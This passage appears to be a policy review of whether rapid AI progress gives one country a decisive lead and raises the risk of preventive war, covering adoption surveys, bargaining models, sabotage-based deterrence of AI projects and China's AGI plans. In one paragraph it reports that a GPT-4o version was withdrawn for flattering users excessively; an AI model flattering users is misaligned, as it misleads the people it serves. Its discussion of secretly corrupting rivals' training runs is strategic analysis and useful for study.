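Falling prices help a country that has few chips but is willing to use less advanced AI than the leader. If cheaper hardware explains the part of the fall that the table shows for computing power, more efficient models explain most of the rest, about 8.5-fold a year. At that rate, in about a year a country with an eighth of the leader's chips could do as much AI work as the leader does today, at today's quality. This supports the view that many states can share in the benefits of AI. But the leader would also have advanced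 by then, and Tabarrok argues that frontier models are also becoming cheaper to run than older models of the same ability.

### Discoveries in mathematics

The most striking evidence of progress comes from mathematics. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

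In November, OpenAI claimed to have proved that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations and no fewer (Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026). Decades of human work had brought the best known exponent down from 3 to about 2.37.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expected the fastest gains in fields like mathematics, where progress depends on reasoning rather than experiments. Computers can also check proofs, so these results fit the pattern in METR's tests. They do not show that AI can choose a research program whose success will take years to judge.

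Neither result by itself changes what a country can build. An aircraft designer gains nothing directly from knowing that an idealized fluid can reach infinite speed. The second result seems more practical because AI chips spend much of their time multiplying matrices, but engineers would still have to show that the new method is faster at the sizes companies use. The result describes how the number of operations grows as matrices become ever larger.

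### How many firms and workers use AI

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 37 percent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

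These surveys measure different things. The Census figure counts firms, so a small firm can count as much as a large one. Gallup's broadest category includes people who ask a chatbot for help three times a year, so its daily figure is more useful. McKinsey's survey comes closest to measuring conversion, but a firm that passes all its savings on to customers might report no effect on profit even if AI had made it more productive.

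The cost of a given level of AI performance fell about 13-fold in a year, yet McKinsey's figure for the share of companies gaining from AI did not change. Price is therefore probably not the main obstacle for most firms. This fits the view of Ding and other adoption theorists that firms mostly lack skills and suitable ways of working.

China's figures are hard to compare with these. The government's goal of 70 percent penetration by 2027 is a target for AI agents, not a count of firms or workers using AI. China was installing nine times as many industrial robots as the United States, but most factory robots do not depend on frontier AI. The robot figure is better evidence that China can build and equip factories quickly than that its firms use AI widely.

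AI's effect on productivity is becoming harder to measure as people grow used to working with it. An early METR experiment found that, in the first half of 2025, experienced software developers took about 20 percent longer to finish tasks when they used AI tools. METR began a larger experiment that August, but many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues think this made AI look less useful than it was, since the developers who gained most from it were probably the ones who stayed away (*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026). Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

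The missing measurements weaken both sides' evidence. An estimated gain may be small only because the people who benefit most have dropped out of the study. But a developer's reluctance to work without AI doesn't show how much more software the developer produces with it.

### How far armed forces have adopted AI

The evidence on military adoption is mostly testimony. Pruet and colleagues interviewed former officials and officers, who often named adoption as the decisive factor, including whether armed forces could build AI into their doctrine and decisions. They said military and civilian leaders' understanding of AI was uneven. One said, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap," meaning that leaders had heard the facts but had too little direct experience to act on them.

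These interviews mainly concern the United States, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in wider government use of AI. Brookes's testimony about China's anti-submarine sensors doesn't show how much of the system relies on advanced AI, and Horowitz's view of China's undersea equipment is a forecast. Neither is enough to rank the two countries with confidence.

Pruet and colleagues write that specialized AI is already changing warfare, and that drones and digital operations in Ukraine have cast doubt on whether large weapons platforms can survive. This example supports Ding and Horowitz, because Ukraine and Russia were not leaders in frontier AI but changed how they fought by adapting fairly cheap equipment under pressure.

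Pruet and colleagues roughly estimated that the United States had more than five million dedicated AI chips in early 2026. In a day, these could produce several times as much text as all the books ever written. Yet they judged that output on this scale was not changing the foundations of national power, either because AI was not yet capable enough or because people had not found the right ways to use it. Aschenbrenner would prefer the first explanation and Ding the second.

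Their judgment dates from February, before the acceleration in OpenAI's loss and the discoveries of the autumn. But those discoveries are too recent to have affected national output or military equipment.

### Where physical limits bind

Power and chips limit how much AI a country can train and run. Pruet and colleagues cite an economic model from Epoch AI in which world productivity doubles in three years if AGI requires a training run 2,500 times larger than any so far. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect training runs to grow about 10,000-fold before they reach limits on power. If both figures use roughly the same baseline, the available power would allow a run only about four times larger than the one in the model. If AGI required more than that, progress would depend on better algorithms or new sources of power.

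Testing causes a different kind of delay than factories do. Showing that an interceptor fails less than once in a thousand attempts takes about 3,000 faultless tests, or more than eight years at one test a day. Ten test ranges working at that rate would take about ten months. Countries can therefore shorten the delay by paying for more ranges, which favors rich countries, but a better AI model shortens it only if its simulations are good enough to replace real tests.

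Procurement adds decades to military adoption. Pruet and colleagues note that AI might upset present defense plans long before current acquisition programs are complete. The Pentagon was due to spend about $140 billion on research, development and testing in 2025, less than large American cloud companies were spending on AI infrastructure. The government can draw on this huge civilian effort without paying for all of it, but it still buys submarines through programs designed for a slower pace of science.

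Most of these limits do not apply to software. An army does not have to wait for a factory before installing a program that finds targets or attacks networks, and Pruet and colleagues cite cybersecurity as a narrow area in which models improved rapidly. If a lead in AI produces military power quickly, it will probably do so through software first. Deterrence between nuclear powers would then depend on how well they protect their command networks, which Winter-Levy considers the most likely weak point.

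### What would separate the two views

People who expect a decisive lead predicted that AI would begin to speed up AI research and that fields that depend on reasoning would make sudden progress. METR's findings at Anthropic support the first prediction. The figures from OpenAI and Google are stronger evidence against their view than the surveys of ordinary firms, because the agents were unreliable at the work that is supposed to start an intelligence explosion.

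Adoption theorists can point to the small share of people who use AI every day and to the unchanged number of companies that profit from it. The speed of invention fits their view less well. Narayanan and Kapoor suspected that AI methods would progress more slowly than enthusiasts thought, but OpenAI's loss figures suggest otherwise for 2026. Their main conclusion doesn't depend on that suspicion, but this also means that no amount of laboratory progress can count as evidence against it.

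Fast progress with slow adoption fits both views, which disagree about what comes next. In *AI 2027*, a few companies automate their own research while most of the economy changes little, and the effects on power come later and suddenly. Ding expects the same early years, followed by decades of gradual change. If this pattern were 90 percent likely under one view and 95 percent likely under the other, someone who began with even odds between them would end up at about 49 to 51 after seeing it.

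Some later observations would be far more informative. If the speed of progress at the same company doubled again without a new training method to explain it, that would suggest that AI's contribution to research is compounding. A rapid rise in the length of real tasks that agents complete with 80 percent reliability would suggest the same, especially if agents also began to design evaluations that researchers found useful. If the speed settles at about twice its old rate and the length of tasks that agents complete with that reliability stays below an hour for several years, the case for a decisive lead will be much weaker.

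National accounts could provide a clearer test. Productivity that doubles in three years grows by 26 percent a year, which any statistical agency would notice. If that growth appeared first in the country with the best models, before most of its firms had changed how they worked, it would contradict Ding. If countries using open models several months old gained just as much, and the gains were larger where there were more engineers, that would support him.

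A government might also learn more from one weapons program than from another benchmark. If the leading country used AI to design, test and field a major new system in two years instead of fifteen, conversion would be much faster than Fearon expects. But the country might not announce it. Pat Fitch, deputy director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, told Pruet and colleagues that the country to watch was the one that "goes quiet" while it turns AI into fusion power or a $500 electric car.

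The two views would also take different amounts of time to test. If most versions of the decisive-lead argument are right, effects should be visible within a few years of automated research, so a long delay would be strong evidence against them. Ding's prediction would take decades to confirm, which is too late to help a government decide what to do in 2027.

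## Whether faster progress makes war more likely

Governments may act on forecasts about AI long before anyone can confirm them. A government that expects a rival to pull far ahead might attack the rival's data centers, or even go to war, while it still has a good chance of success. Such a war would be *preventive*, meaning that it is begun to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, whereas in a *preemptive* war a state attacks because it thinks its opponent is about to attack.

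### The commitment problem

War is destructive, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) examines why they sometimes fail. One reason is that each side has private information about its own strength and reasons to bluff. Another is the *commitment problem*. A rising state can promise not to use its future strength to demand more, but no court can enforce the promise, and the state will later gain by breaking it. Its rival knows this and may prefer to fight now, even if neither side is mistaken about anything. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell found that several apparently different causes of war share the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power.

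A simple version has two periods. Two states divide a benefit, such as the income from a territory, that is worth 1 in each period. A war decides who gets all of it from then on, but also does lasting damage. Let w₁ be what the declining state can expect per period if it fights now, after subtracting the damage, and w₂ what it can expect if it fights in the second period. Fighting now is worth 2w₁. If it waits, the most its rival can give it in the first period is the whole benefit. In the second period the rival will offer only w₂, because that is just enough to prevent a war. The declining state therefore prefers war now if 2w₁ > 1 + w₂, which is the same as

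w₁ − w₂ > 1 − w₁

The left side is what the state loses by waiting. The right side is the most that its rival can offer as compensation.

Suppose the declining state has a 70 percent chance of winning now and a 20 percent chance later, and would lose 0.1 per period to war damage. Then w₁ is 0.6 and w₂ is 0.1. Fighting now is worth 1.2, while waiting is worth at most 1.1, so it attacks. If its chance of winning fell only to 40 percent, w₂ would be 0.3 and waiting could be worth 1.3. The two states could then find a deal that both preferred to war.

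### The same shift at different speeds

A rising state can compensate its rival for a small loss of power, but not for a large, sudden one. To compare speeds, suppose again that the declining state's prospects fall from 0.6 to 0.1, but that both states care about the indefinite future and value each year 10 percent less than the year before. Fighting now is worth 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6. Waiting is worth at most 1 + 9w₂, where w₂ is what the declining state could expect from a war a year later.

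| Time the fall takes | Fall in the first year | Value of fighting now | Most it can get by waiting | Is a peaceful deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.50 | 6.0 | 1.9 | No |
| 5 years | 0.10 | 6.0 | 5.5 | No |
| 10 years | 0.05 | 6.0 | 5.95 | No |
| 15 years | 0.033 | 6.0 | 6.1 | Yes |

The total shift is the same in every row. If it took 15 years, the rising state could keep the peace by giving its rival 90 percent of the benefit in the first year and about three percentage points less each year while the shift continued. No offer would be enough if the shift took one year. In this example, the threshold above which no offer would be enough is a fall of about 0.044 a year. Negotiating more often would hardly change this threshold, because each concession would also cover a shorter time.

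These figures understate the restraining effect of nuclear weapons. If the declining state would lose most of what it has in a war, w₁ is close to zero and the state should accept almost any shift. A state that expects its rival to destroy or subjugate it later may be an exception, because waiting could be as bad as fighting. History also gives reason to doubt that an expected shift in power will lead to war. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons and knew it would eventually lose that monopoly. It did bomb Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025, but Iran was much weaker and had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

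### Gradual, abrupt and uneven progress

Pruet and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI. They imagine two nations, one of which leads in AI and can either race ahead or agree to preserve rough parity. The other is permanently behind and can either attack the leader's AI program or wait. If AI's benefits arrive gradually, the second nation would lose by attacking and could tolerate the results of waiting. If AI quickly gives the leader a decisive advantage, waiting could hurt the second nation more than attacking would. They add that a nation is less likely to strike first if it believes it has time to respond.

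Their gradual case can still be fast, however. They define it by how smoothly capabilities improve as developers add resources, such as computing power. If the leader increased its computing power tenfold in a year, AI could improve smoothly with each additional chip and still shift the balance of power faster than a rival would accept. A government worried about war should therefore watch how much the balance shifts each year, as well as whether the technology improves in jumps.

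"Spiky" AI, which has a few extraordinary abilities, lies between the two cases. The danger depends on which ability suddenly improves. Superhuman skill at proving theorems would barely change who would win a war that year, but the ability to disable a nuclear command network might change it completely, even if the AI was mediocre at everything else. However, a rival can concentrate its defenses on one narrow threat more easily than it can match a general advance.

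Pruet and colleagues write that game theory can formalize the incentive to attack, citing *Game Theory in Defence Applications* (Ho, Rajagopalan and colleagues, 2022). That article reviews 29 papers, most of them about command and control, with a focus on sensing, tracking and sensor networks. It is a reasonable introduction to tools such as the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. But it only weakly supports the conclusion, because it covers military decisions in general, such as assigning weapons to targets, and not the choices of a country that has fallen behind in AI.

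A closer match is the model by Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*. In their model the leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. The rival decides whether to attack before the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage. If the rival waits, the leader then chooses whether to exploit that advantage. An attack always succeeds in their model, but allowing for failure gives a simple rule. The rival attacks if

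s × q × L > c

Here s is the chance that an attack stops the leader, q is the chance that the leader would otherwise gain dominance and exploit it, L is how much the rival would then lose, and c is how much the rival would lose by attacking, including through retaliation. Suppose s is 80 percent, q is 50 percent and c is 30. If gradual progress limits the possible loss L to 20, the left side is 8 and the rival waits. If uneven progress raises L to 60, the left side is 24, still a little below c, and the rival waits. If abrupt progress raises L to 100, the left side is 40 and the rival attacks.

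### Whether a faster race could be safer

Sarah Kreps's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues makes the best-developed case for speed. She assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away and that the main danger is the ambiguous period before it arrives, which she argues a faster race would shorten. The period is ambiguous because governments cannot easily see progress in a rival's data and code, whereas they can count its missiles. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

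Kreps's argument requires some transparency as well as speed. Governments would need to see signals such as published test results and the scale of training runs, though not the designs themselves. She also expects AGI to help once it exists, for example by simulating the economic effects of sanctions or estimating whether a blockade would lead to a wider war. If rivals used compatible simulations, they might at least agree on the likely consequences of a move. Kreps acknowledges that shared systems could also lead rivals to make the same mistakes, particularly if leaders treated the output as neutral truth.

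A short race to AGI could be safer than a long one even if each year were more dangerous. A 2 percent annual chance of war adds up to about 45 percent over 30 years but only about 10 percent over five, so the shorter race would be safer overall unless it raised the annual risk almost sixfold. This assumes that the danger ends when AGI arrives. People who expect AGI to bring sudden dominance would reject that assumption.

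Transparency also addresses only one of the two causes of war described above. Better information helps if states would fight because they misjudge each other, but not in a pure commitment problem, where they already know everything relevant. A government that could see that its rival would dominate it within a year would have a stronger reason to attack than one that was unsure. Openness should therefore calm a rival when the coming shift in power is small, but could alarm it when the shift is large and close.

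Kreps recognizes that states may not choose openness, because a state that reveals its progress could lose out to one that hides it. She suggests tracking computing power, auditing hardware and monitoring energy use, which would reveal less than full inspections. Events in 2026 have not followed what she recommends very closely. Progress at Anthropic sped up, but the company redacted most of METR's best evidence about it.

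Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who wrote another chapter of the collection, thinks racing itself makes both caution and cooperation harder. In 2023, companies sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 they typically reported giving outside testers a few days to a few weeks. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively. Brundage also points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a policy that allowed it to relax its safeguards if competitors did.

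This evidence concerns commercial products, and testing may be shorter partly because companies have more experience. Brundage accepts that experience is part of the reason, but argues that if it were the only one, companies would release models with fewer known faults. He expects armed forces to face the same pressure, because a government that is much more cautious than its rivals will find the delay intolerable. One result could be a *flash war*, in which automated weapons on both sides react to each other so fast that a small incident becomes a major conflict before leaders understand it, and hotlines might be too slow to help. The term comes from the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in share prices.

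Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, presumes that wars do not start by accident and considers the historical evidence for this strong. Brundage in effect replies that leaders in past crises had at least a little time to talk and think, and that automated systems could remove that time. No one has yet observed two highly automated armies in a crisis, so the historical record cannot settle the disagreement. It does suggest that keeping people in charge of decisions to escalate would preserve one of the conditions under which accidental war has been rare.

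Kreps and Brundage also have very different speeds in mind. Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027, computers would do almost all economically valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people. What Kreps considers a fast race could still be slower than that. If Brundage is roughly right, the decades of ambiguity she fears will not happen, and her argument gives little reason to accelerate further.

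### Why beliefs about AI matter

Mueller argues that the actual rate of progress matters less for deterrence than what leaders believe about it. War requires a motive to attack and a decision that attacking is worth the risk, which leaders make with whatever information they have. In the rule above, q and L are therefore the rival's own estimates. A breakthrough that nobody noticed would not raise them, but a false rumor that one country was a month from superintelligence could raise them as much as a real breakthrough.

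Forecasts of AGI's military potential can therefore make war more likely. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell that potential if its rival is already insecure. He concedes that governments have less influence on this discussion than companies, which have strong incentives to make bold claims to investors. Fearon may be right to doubt that AGI could enable a disarming nuclear strike, but this would avert a preventive war only if the frightened government shared his doubts.

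Mueller also questions whether China would want to stop American progress. Its leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then copy the technology and put it to better use. An attack would destroy research they hoped to acquire. They might also doubt that Washington could control or use a private company's AGI. Easy catch-up lowers L in the rule, because a rival that can copy a breakthrough within months loses less by arriving second.

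### Deterring a bid for dominance with sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of attack to keep the peace. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, and call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) explain in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that MAIM is an analogue of the mutual assured destruction that nuclear weapons make possible.

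The sabotage could escalate in steps. A state might begin by spying on an AI project and then secretly corrupt its training runs. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them and, as a last resort, bomb the data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think AI projects are so easy to sabotage that this form of deterrence already exists. They want states to make it more stable by agreeing on what would provoke each step and building data centers far from cities.

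MAIM would solve the commitment problem without requiring anyone to trust a promise, because the leading state would hold back if it expected its bid to fail. But a state carrying out the MAIM threat would have to act before its rival had done any harm, based on a judgment about how capable an AI system was about to become. Nuclear deterrence normally threatens retaliation after an attack, when there is little doubt that one has occurred.

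That judgment could be very difficult. Governments can spot a large data center by satellite and estimate how many chips it holds. Brundage notes that outsiders may still not know who controls the chips or what they are doing, and that better algorithms let a developer achieve more with the same hardware. Suppose 5 of every 100 large AI projects are bids for dominance. An intelligence agency that recognized 90 percent of those bids and wrongly suspected 10 percent of the other projects would identify 14 projects on average. Only 4 or 5 of them would be real bids, so a government that acted on every suspicion would mostly sabotage ordinary research.

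Hendrycks and his coauthors would rely on espionage and, if states agreed, on inspections. They would focus on projects that try to hand AI research over entirely to AI, a threshold that is easier to define than superintelligence. That would reduce false alarms, but the threshold may already be getting harder to identify. AI companies have been automating their research one task at a time, and a rival could not easily tell from outside when the research no longer needed people.

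A second difficulty is that the attacks that are easiest to hide may be too weak to work. The American AI industry is large and spread across many companies and sites. Mueller thinks crippling it with physical attacks would take more than a few small strikes, and an attack on that scale would be impossible to disguise and could lead to a major war. A subtle cyberattack is safer for the attacker but may only delay one project. If engineers mistook the damage for an ordinary software fault, the leader would not even take it as a warning to stop.

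The leader would want to deter sabotage by threatening to respond, but it could not punish an attacker it had failed to identify. Mueller warns that even if the leader could identify the attacker, threatening to destroy an equal number of the attacker's AI facilities might not be enough. The country that is behind might welcome an exchange that damaged both AI industries, because it would lose less than the leader. The leader would then have to threaten something worse than an equal response, with a higher risk of escalation.

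Faster progress makes both difficulties worse. If an agency needs four months to confirm what a project is doing and the government needs two more to prepare an attack, sabotage can work only if the leader is at least six months from dominance. If faster progress cut the final stage to three months, the rival would have to attack before it had confirmed what the project was doing. Hendrycks and his coauthors recommend preparing cyberattacks in advance, which would shorten the preparation time but do little to speed up confirmation. A country that found malware planted in its systems might also conclude that an attack was imminent.

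A successful attack would also delay the leader for only a limited time. A three-month setback would halve a six-month lead. If capability doubles every two months, the leader's advantage would fall from a factor of 8 to about 2.8, and the leader would then have strong reason to rebuild somewhere more secure and secret. Sabotage could still deter the leader if repeated small attacks convinced it that a bid for dominance would never succeed. That is more plausible if AI progress depends on enormous data centers than if a breakthrough makes a small one sufficient.

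Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have defended deterrence by arguing that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them." Patell and Guest object that this remark overlooks that states could deliberately build that trust.

### Making attacks less likely to succeed

RAND's AGI Rideout strategy tries to make an attack less useful rather than change the rival's intentions. Frelinger and Mueller took inspiration from developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They think an all-out race is dangerous because it is driven by the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain a lasting, overwhelming advantage.

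Making the AI industry more resilient, as they propose, lowers s, an attack's chance of success. In the earlier example of abrupt progress, the left side was 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 40, above the cost of 30. If backup data centers and power supplies cut s to 0.5, the left side would fall to 25 and the rival would wait. The defenses they recommend against AI-enabled weapons matter most if the United States is the country falling behind, because these defenses would reduce what it could lose to a rival's AI, and so its own temptation to attack.

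But resilience works poorly against attacks that cost almost nothing. If a cyberattack costs the rival only 2 instead of 30, its chance of success would have to fall below 4 percent before the rival gave up. Mueller identifies other drawbacks in his chapter of the collection. A government pays for protection in advance, whether or not anyone attacks, and an attacker can look for any remaining weak point. Most American AI infrastructure belongs to companies that may resist paying for duplicates they hope never to use.

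### Reassuring the rival

Patell and Guest focus on q instead. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. They call this strategy *restraint*, and say it might not be the best one available. Unlike slowing AI development or sharing it to preserve a balance of power, restraint would still let the United States take the lead.

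They describe two reasons why such a promise is hard to believe. The *power shift problem* is that a penalty large enough to restrain the United States today might seem trivial to it once it has overwhelming power. The *type shift problem* is that intentions can change. Voters may elect a more aggressive president, or leaders who sincerely favored restraint may discover that they enjoy dominance. A rival therefore has to predict how a government will behave in a situation no government has experienced.

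Some familiar ways of showing good faith can fail in the model. A *sunk cost* is an expense that a state pays immediately and never recovers, whatever it does later. Paying it doesn't prove sincerity, because an aggressive state would pay it too. An aggressive state gains even more than a restrained one from avoiding an attack until it is dominant. *Tying hands* means accepting a penalty that applies only if the state later breaks its promise. This can work only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from domination. If domination is worth 100 to an aggressive government and breaking a promise would lose it 40 in reputation, it will still break the promise.

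As modest first steps, the United States could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, write that principle into the documents that specify how AI models should behave, and require more congressional oversight of secret weapons programs and first strikes. These measures would not bind a determined president, and some could backfire. For example, a new rule about AI-designed weapons might suggest that the United States was close to having them.

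Stronger guarantees are more speculative. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country, use them remotely, and lose them if it attacked a rival. It could build weapons that fire only in response to aggression, or arrange for some of its military systems to shut down automatically if it struck first. A rival would have to verify that the United States had no secret weapons or data centers without these restrictions. Rapid growth would also weaken a financial penalty. If the economy doubled every three years, a deposit worth 3 percent of annual output would be worth about 0.3 percent of annual output after ten years.

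Restraint looks more practical when the rival is uncertain. Patell and Guest point out that the rival may doubt whether AI can provide a decisive advantage, whether the United States is on track to get one, and whether it would use one aggressively. If the rival thinks each of these has an independent 50 percent chance of being true, q is only 12.5 percent. The left side of the rule is then 10, well below the cost of 30, and the rival needs no further reassurance. A rival that was certain of all three would need enough reassurance to lower q to 37.5 percent. The promise may not have to last forever, since the rival might expect to catch up.

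Reassurance therefore matters most in an intermediate range, where rivals are worried but not yet convinced. Faster progress could move them through that range quickly by settling their doubts about the technology before either side had built any trust. So modest measures are probably worth taking early, while breaking a promise would still have noticeable consequences.

The two strategies can also interfere with each other. Keeping chips abroad as a guarantee makes them easier to seize, while AGI Rideout would make the AI industry harder to attack. A very resilient industry would weaken deterrence by sabotage, which depends on the leader remaining vulnerable. Mueller concludes that a state cannot maximize both protection and the vulnerability that reassures a rival. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* nevertheless proposes combining mutual restraint, assurance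 and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

Several measures fit both strategies. Better methods of tracing cyberattacks would deter saboteurs and make governments less likely to blame the wrong country for a failed training run. Backup power and spare computing capacity protect an AI industry without adding much offensive capability. Mueller also recommends talks between the United States and China on reducing AI risks, though he expects them to make the status quo only slightly more acceptable to either side.

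## What scholars of international relations say the frameworks leave out

Most of the forecasts and models described so far assume that the technology improves at a given speed and focus on how the United States and China should respond. Scholars of international relations and others object that governments and companies partly choose that speed. They also argue that China may not be racing toward AGI, that companies and smaller states have power of their own, and that the first country to build AGI might be unable to control it.

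### Pace as a choice

*Technological determinism* is the belief that technology develops by its own logic and leaves society to adapt. In *Technological change and international relations*, Drezner (2019) accepts that technology changes world politics but argues that world politics also changes how fast technology advances. He adds that every new technology creates winners and losers, whose preferences change as a result.

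In *Technological Change and the International System* (2021), Helen Milner and Sondre Solstad present statistical evidence that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is less concentrated among states, and that governments promote adoption partly because they worry about foreign competition. If this holds for AI, it suggests that governments would push adoption hard while countries were closely matched and ease off if one came to dominate. Sytsma's model doesn't capture this change because it holds adoption rates constant for 20 years.

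In November 2023 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, asked ten scholars whether AI requires a new theory of international relations. According to Hüsch's *RUSI Disruptive Technologies Workshop Report*, one said the discipline "had a technology problem." Scholars had often discussed technology without treating it as a concept in its own right. The participants disagreed about whether to develop a new theory, partly because they had different periods in mind. Some thought AI, at least for now, mostly amplified existing rivalries. Others thought its effects were already groundbreaking because it could take over decisions as well as physical work.

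In 2026 some of the people building frontier AI began to treat its pace as something governments could set. On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposes a general pause but called for a slowdown in September and proposed legislation in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would let the government block risky training and would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

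Such a wait could slow a company's progress by a third if the company would otherwise produce a much stronger model every six months, since waiting 90 days each time would lengthen its cycle to nine months. A rival that started six months behind and did not wait would catch up after two cycles. But a rival that relied on distilling the leader's models would slow down too, so how much of its lead the company loses depends on how the rival is keeping up.

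Forecasters can reply that companies and governments can choose the pace only together, because competition limits what any one of them can do. Bauschard (2026), who criticizes Amodei's September argument about China, agrees in *The Race to What?* that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. Rendall and colleagues add that, in the long run, better algorithms will probably make it possible to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A slowdown would then only delay superintelligence, though the delay could still be valuable to a navy that needed three more years to protect its submarines.

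Politics also influences the pace of the proposals. *AI leaders beg*, a December 2026 Axios article, reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves. Drezner describes this kind of dispute between likely winners and losers.

Governments have more direct control over conversion than over invention. Rendall and colleagues write that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production, citing Paul Scharre's chapter in *Geopolitics of AI* (2026, edited by Hal Brands) as well as Fearon's. A government writes its own procurement rules, so it can decide to field new weapons faster.

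AI might eventually make the pace of its own development easier to control. Rendall and colleagues, citing Jim Baker's chapter in the same collection, note that AGI could help countries make binding commitments. Agreements to slow down often fail because each side expects the other to cheat, and reliable enforcement would remove that fear. However, the AI systems capable of enforcing such an agreement might be the ones it was meant to delay.

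### How the idea of a race spread

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, from the online publication Transformer, traces the history of the belief that the United States and China are racing toward AGI. American fears date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

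Companies later used the race with China to argue for many different policies. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind China. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests said it would let China take the lead. In its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal.

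The idea of a race can support different policies. The Biden administration restricted chip exports partly because its officials feared that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance. Several of Trump's officials doubt that AGI is close and describe a race to get the world to use American technology. Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to make its own.

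The history explains why the idea spread so easily in Washington, but judging whether it is true requires evidence about China. A company that sells defense software profits from warnings about China whether or not they are accurate, so its interest doesn't show that they are false. Transformer also discloses that its main funder supported two of the research organizations it names as having shaped the Biden administration's thinking.

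### What China is trying to do

China's official plans give more attention to adoption than to AGI. Neither AGI nor superintelligence appears in the AI Plus plan, according to Transformer, and the five-year plan released in March 2026 commits the country only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has also made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a serious national AGI project would probably require. The usual Chinese term for AGI is also less dramatic than the English one, and translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence."

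Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) that Xi Jinping sees AI as a way to improve a huge number of industries, and that it is by far the technology China's leaders care about most. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that this priority is also political, because officials want AI to be widely used within China in ways they can monitor and steer.

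Others find China more ambitious about AGI. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, agrees that China is ahead of the United States in spreading AI through society but denies that China has given AGI less emphasis. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* that Beijing is pursuing both AGI and wide adoption.

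China may also be pursuing AGI in a way that American observers do not recognize. *China's Embodied AI* (Chang, Weber and Chou, 2025) describes state support for AI in robots and drones, both as a business and as a path to AGI. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect human-level AI to emerge from experience in the physical world. Americans are more likely to expect it to come from sudden, rapid advances in software. Each view suits what the country already has. China, for example, has many robot makers and few advanced chips. An American agency that looked only for enormous training runs might therefore miss much of China's effort.

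The case that Chinese companies want AGI has become stronger since September 2025, when The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* called the idea of a mutual race misleading. A leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting showed that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, was devoted to building AGI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that by November the developer Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training." jacquesthibs thinks Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

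Much of the disagreement comes from treating China as one actor. State plans are good evidence of what officials will pay for, and the leaked transcript is good evidence of what one founder wants. Spending is harder to interpret. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion from investors, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. That gap could reflect modest ambitions or a shortage of money and chips. The Chinese army's newspaper has published an article on warfare in an age of AGI (in English as *PLA Daily translation*), which is evidence of interest in the subject but not of a national program.

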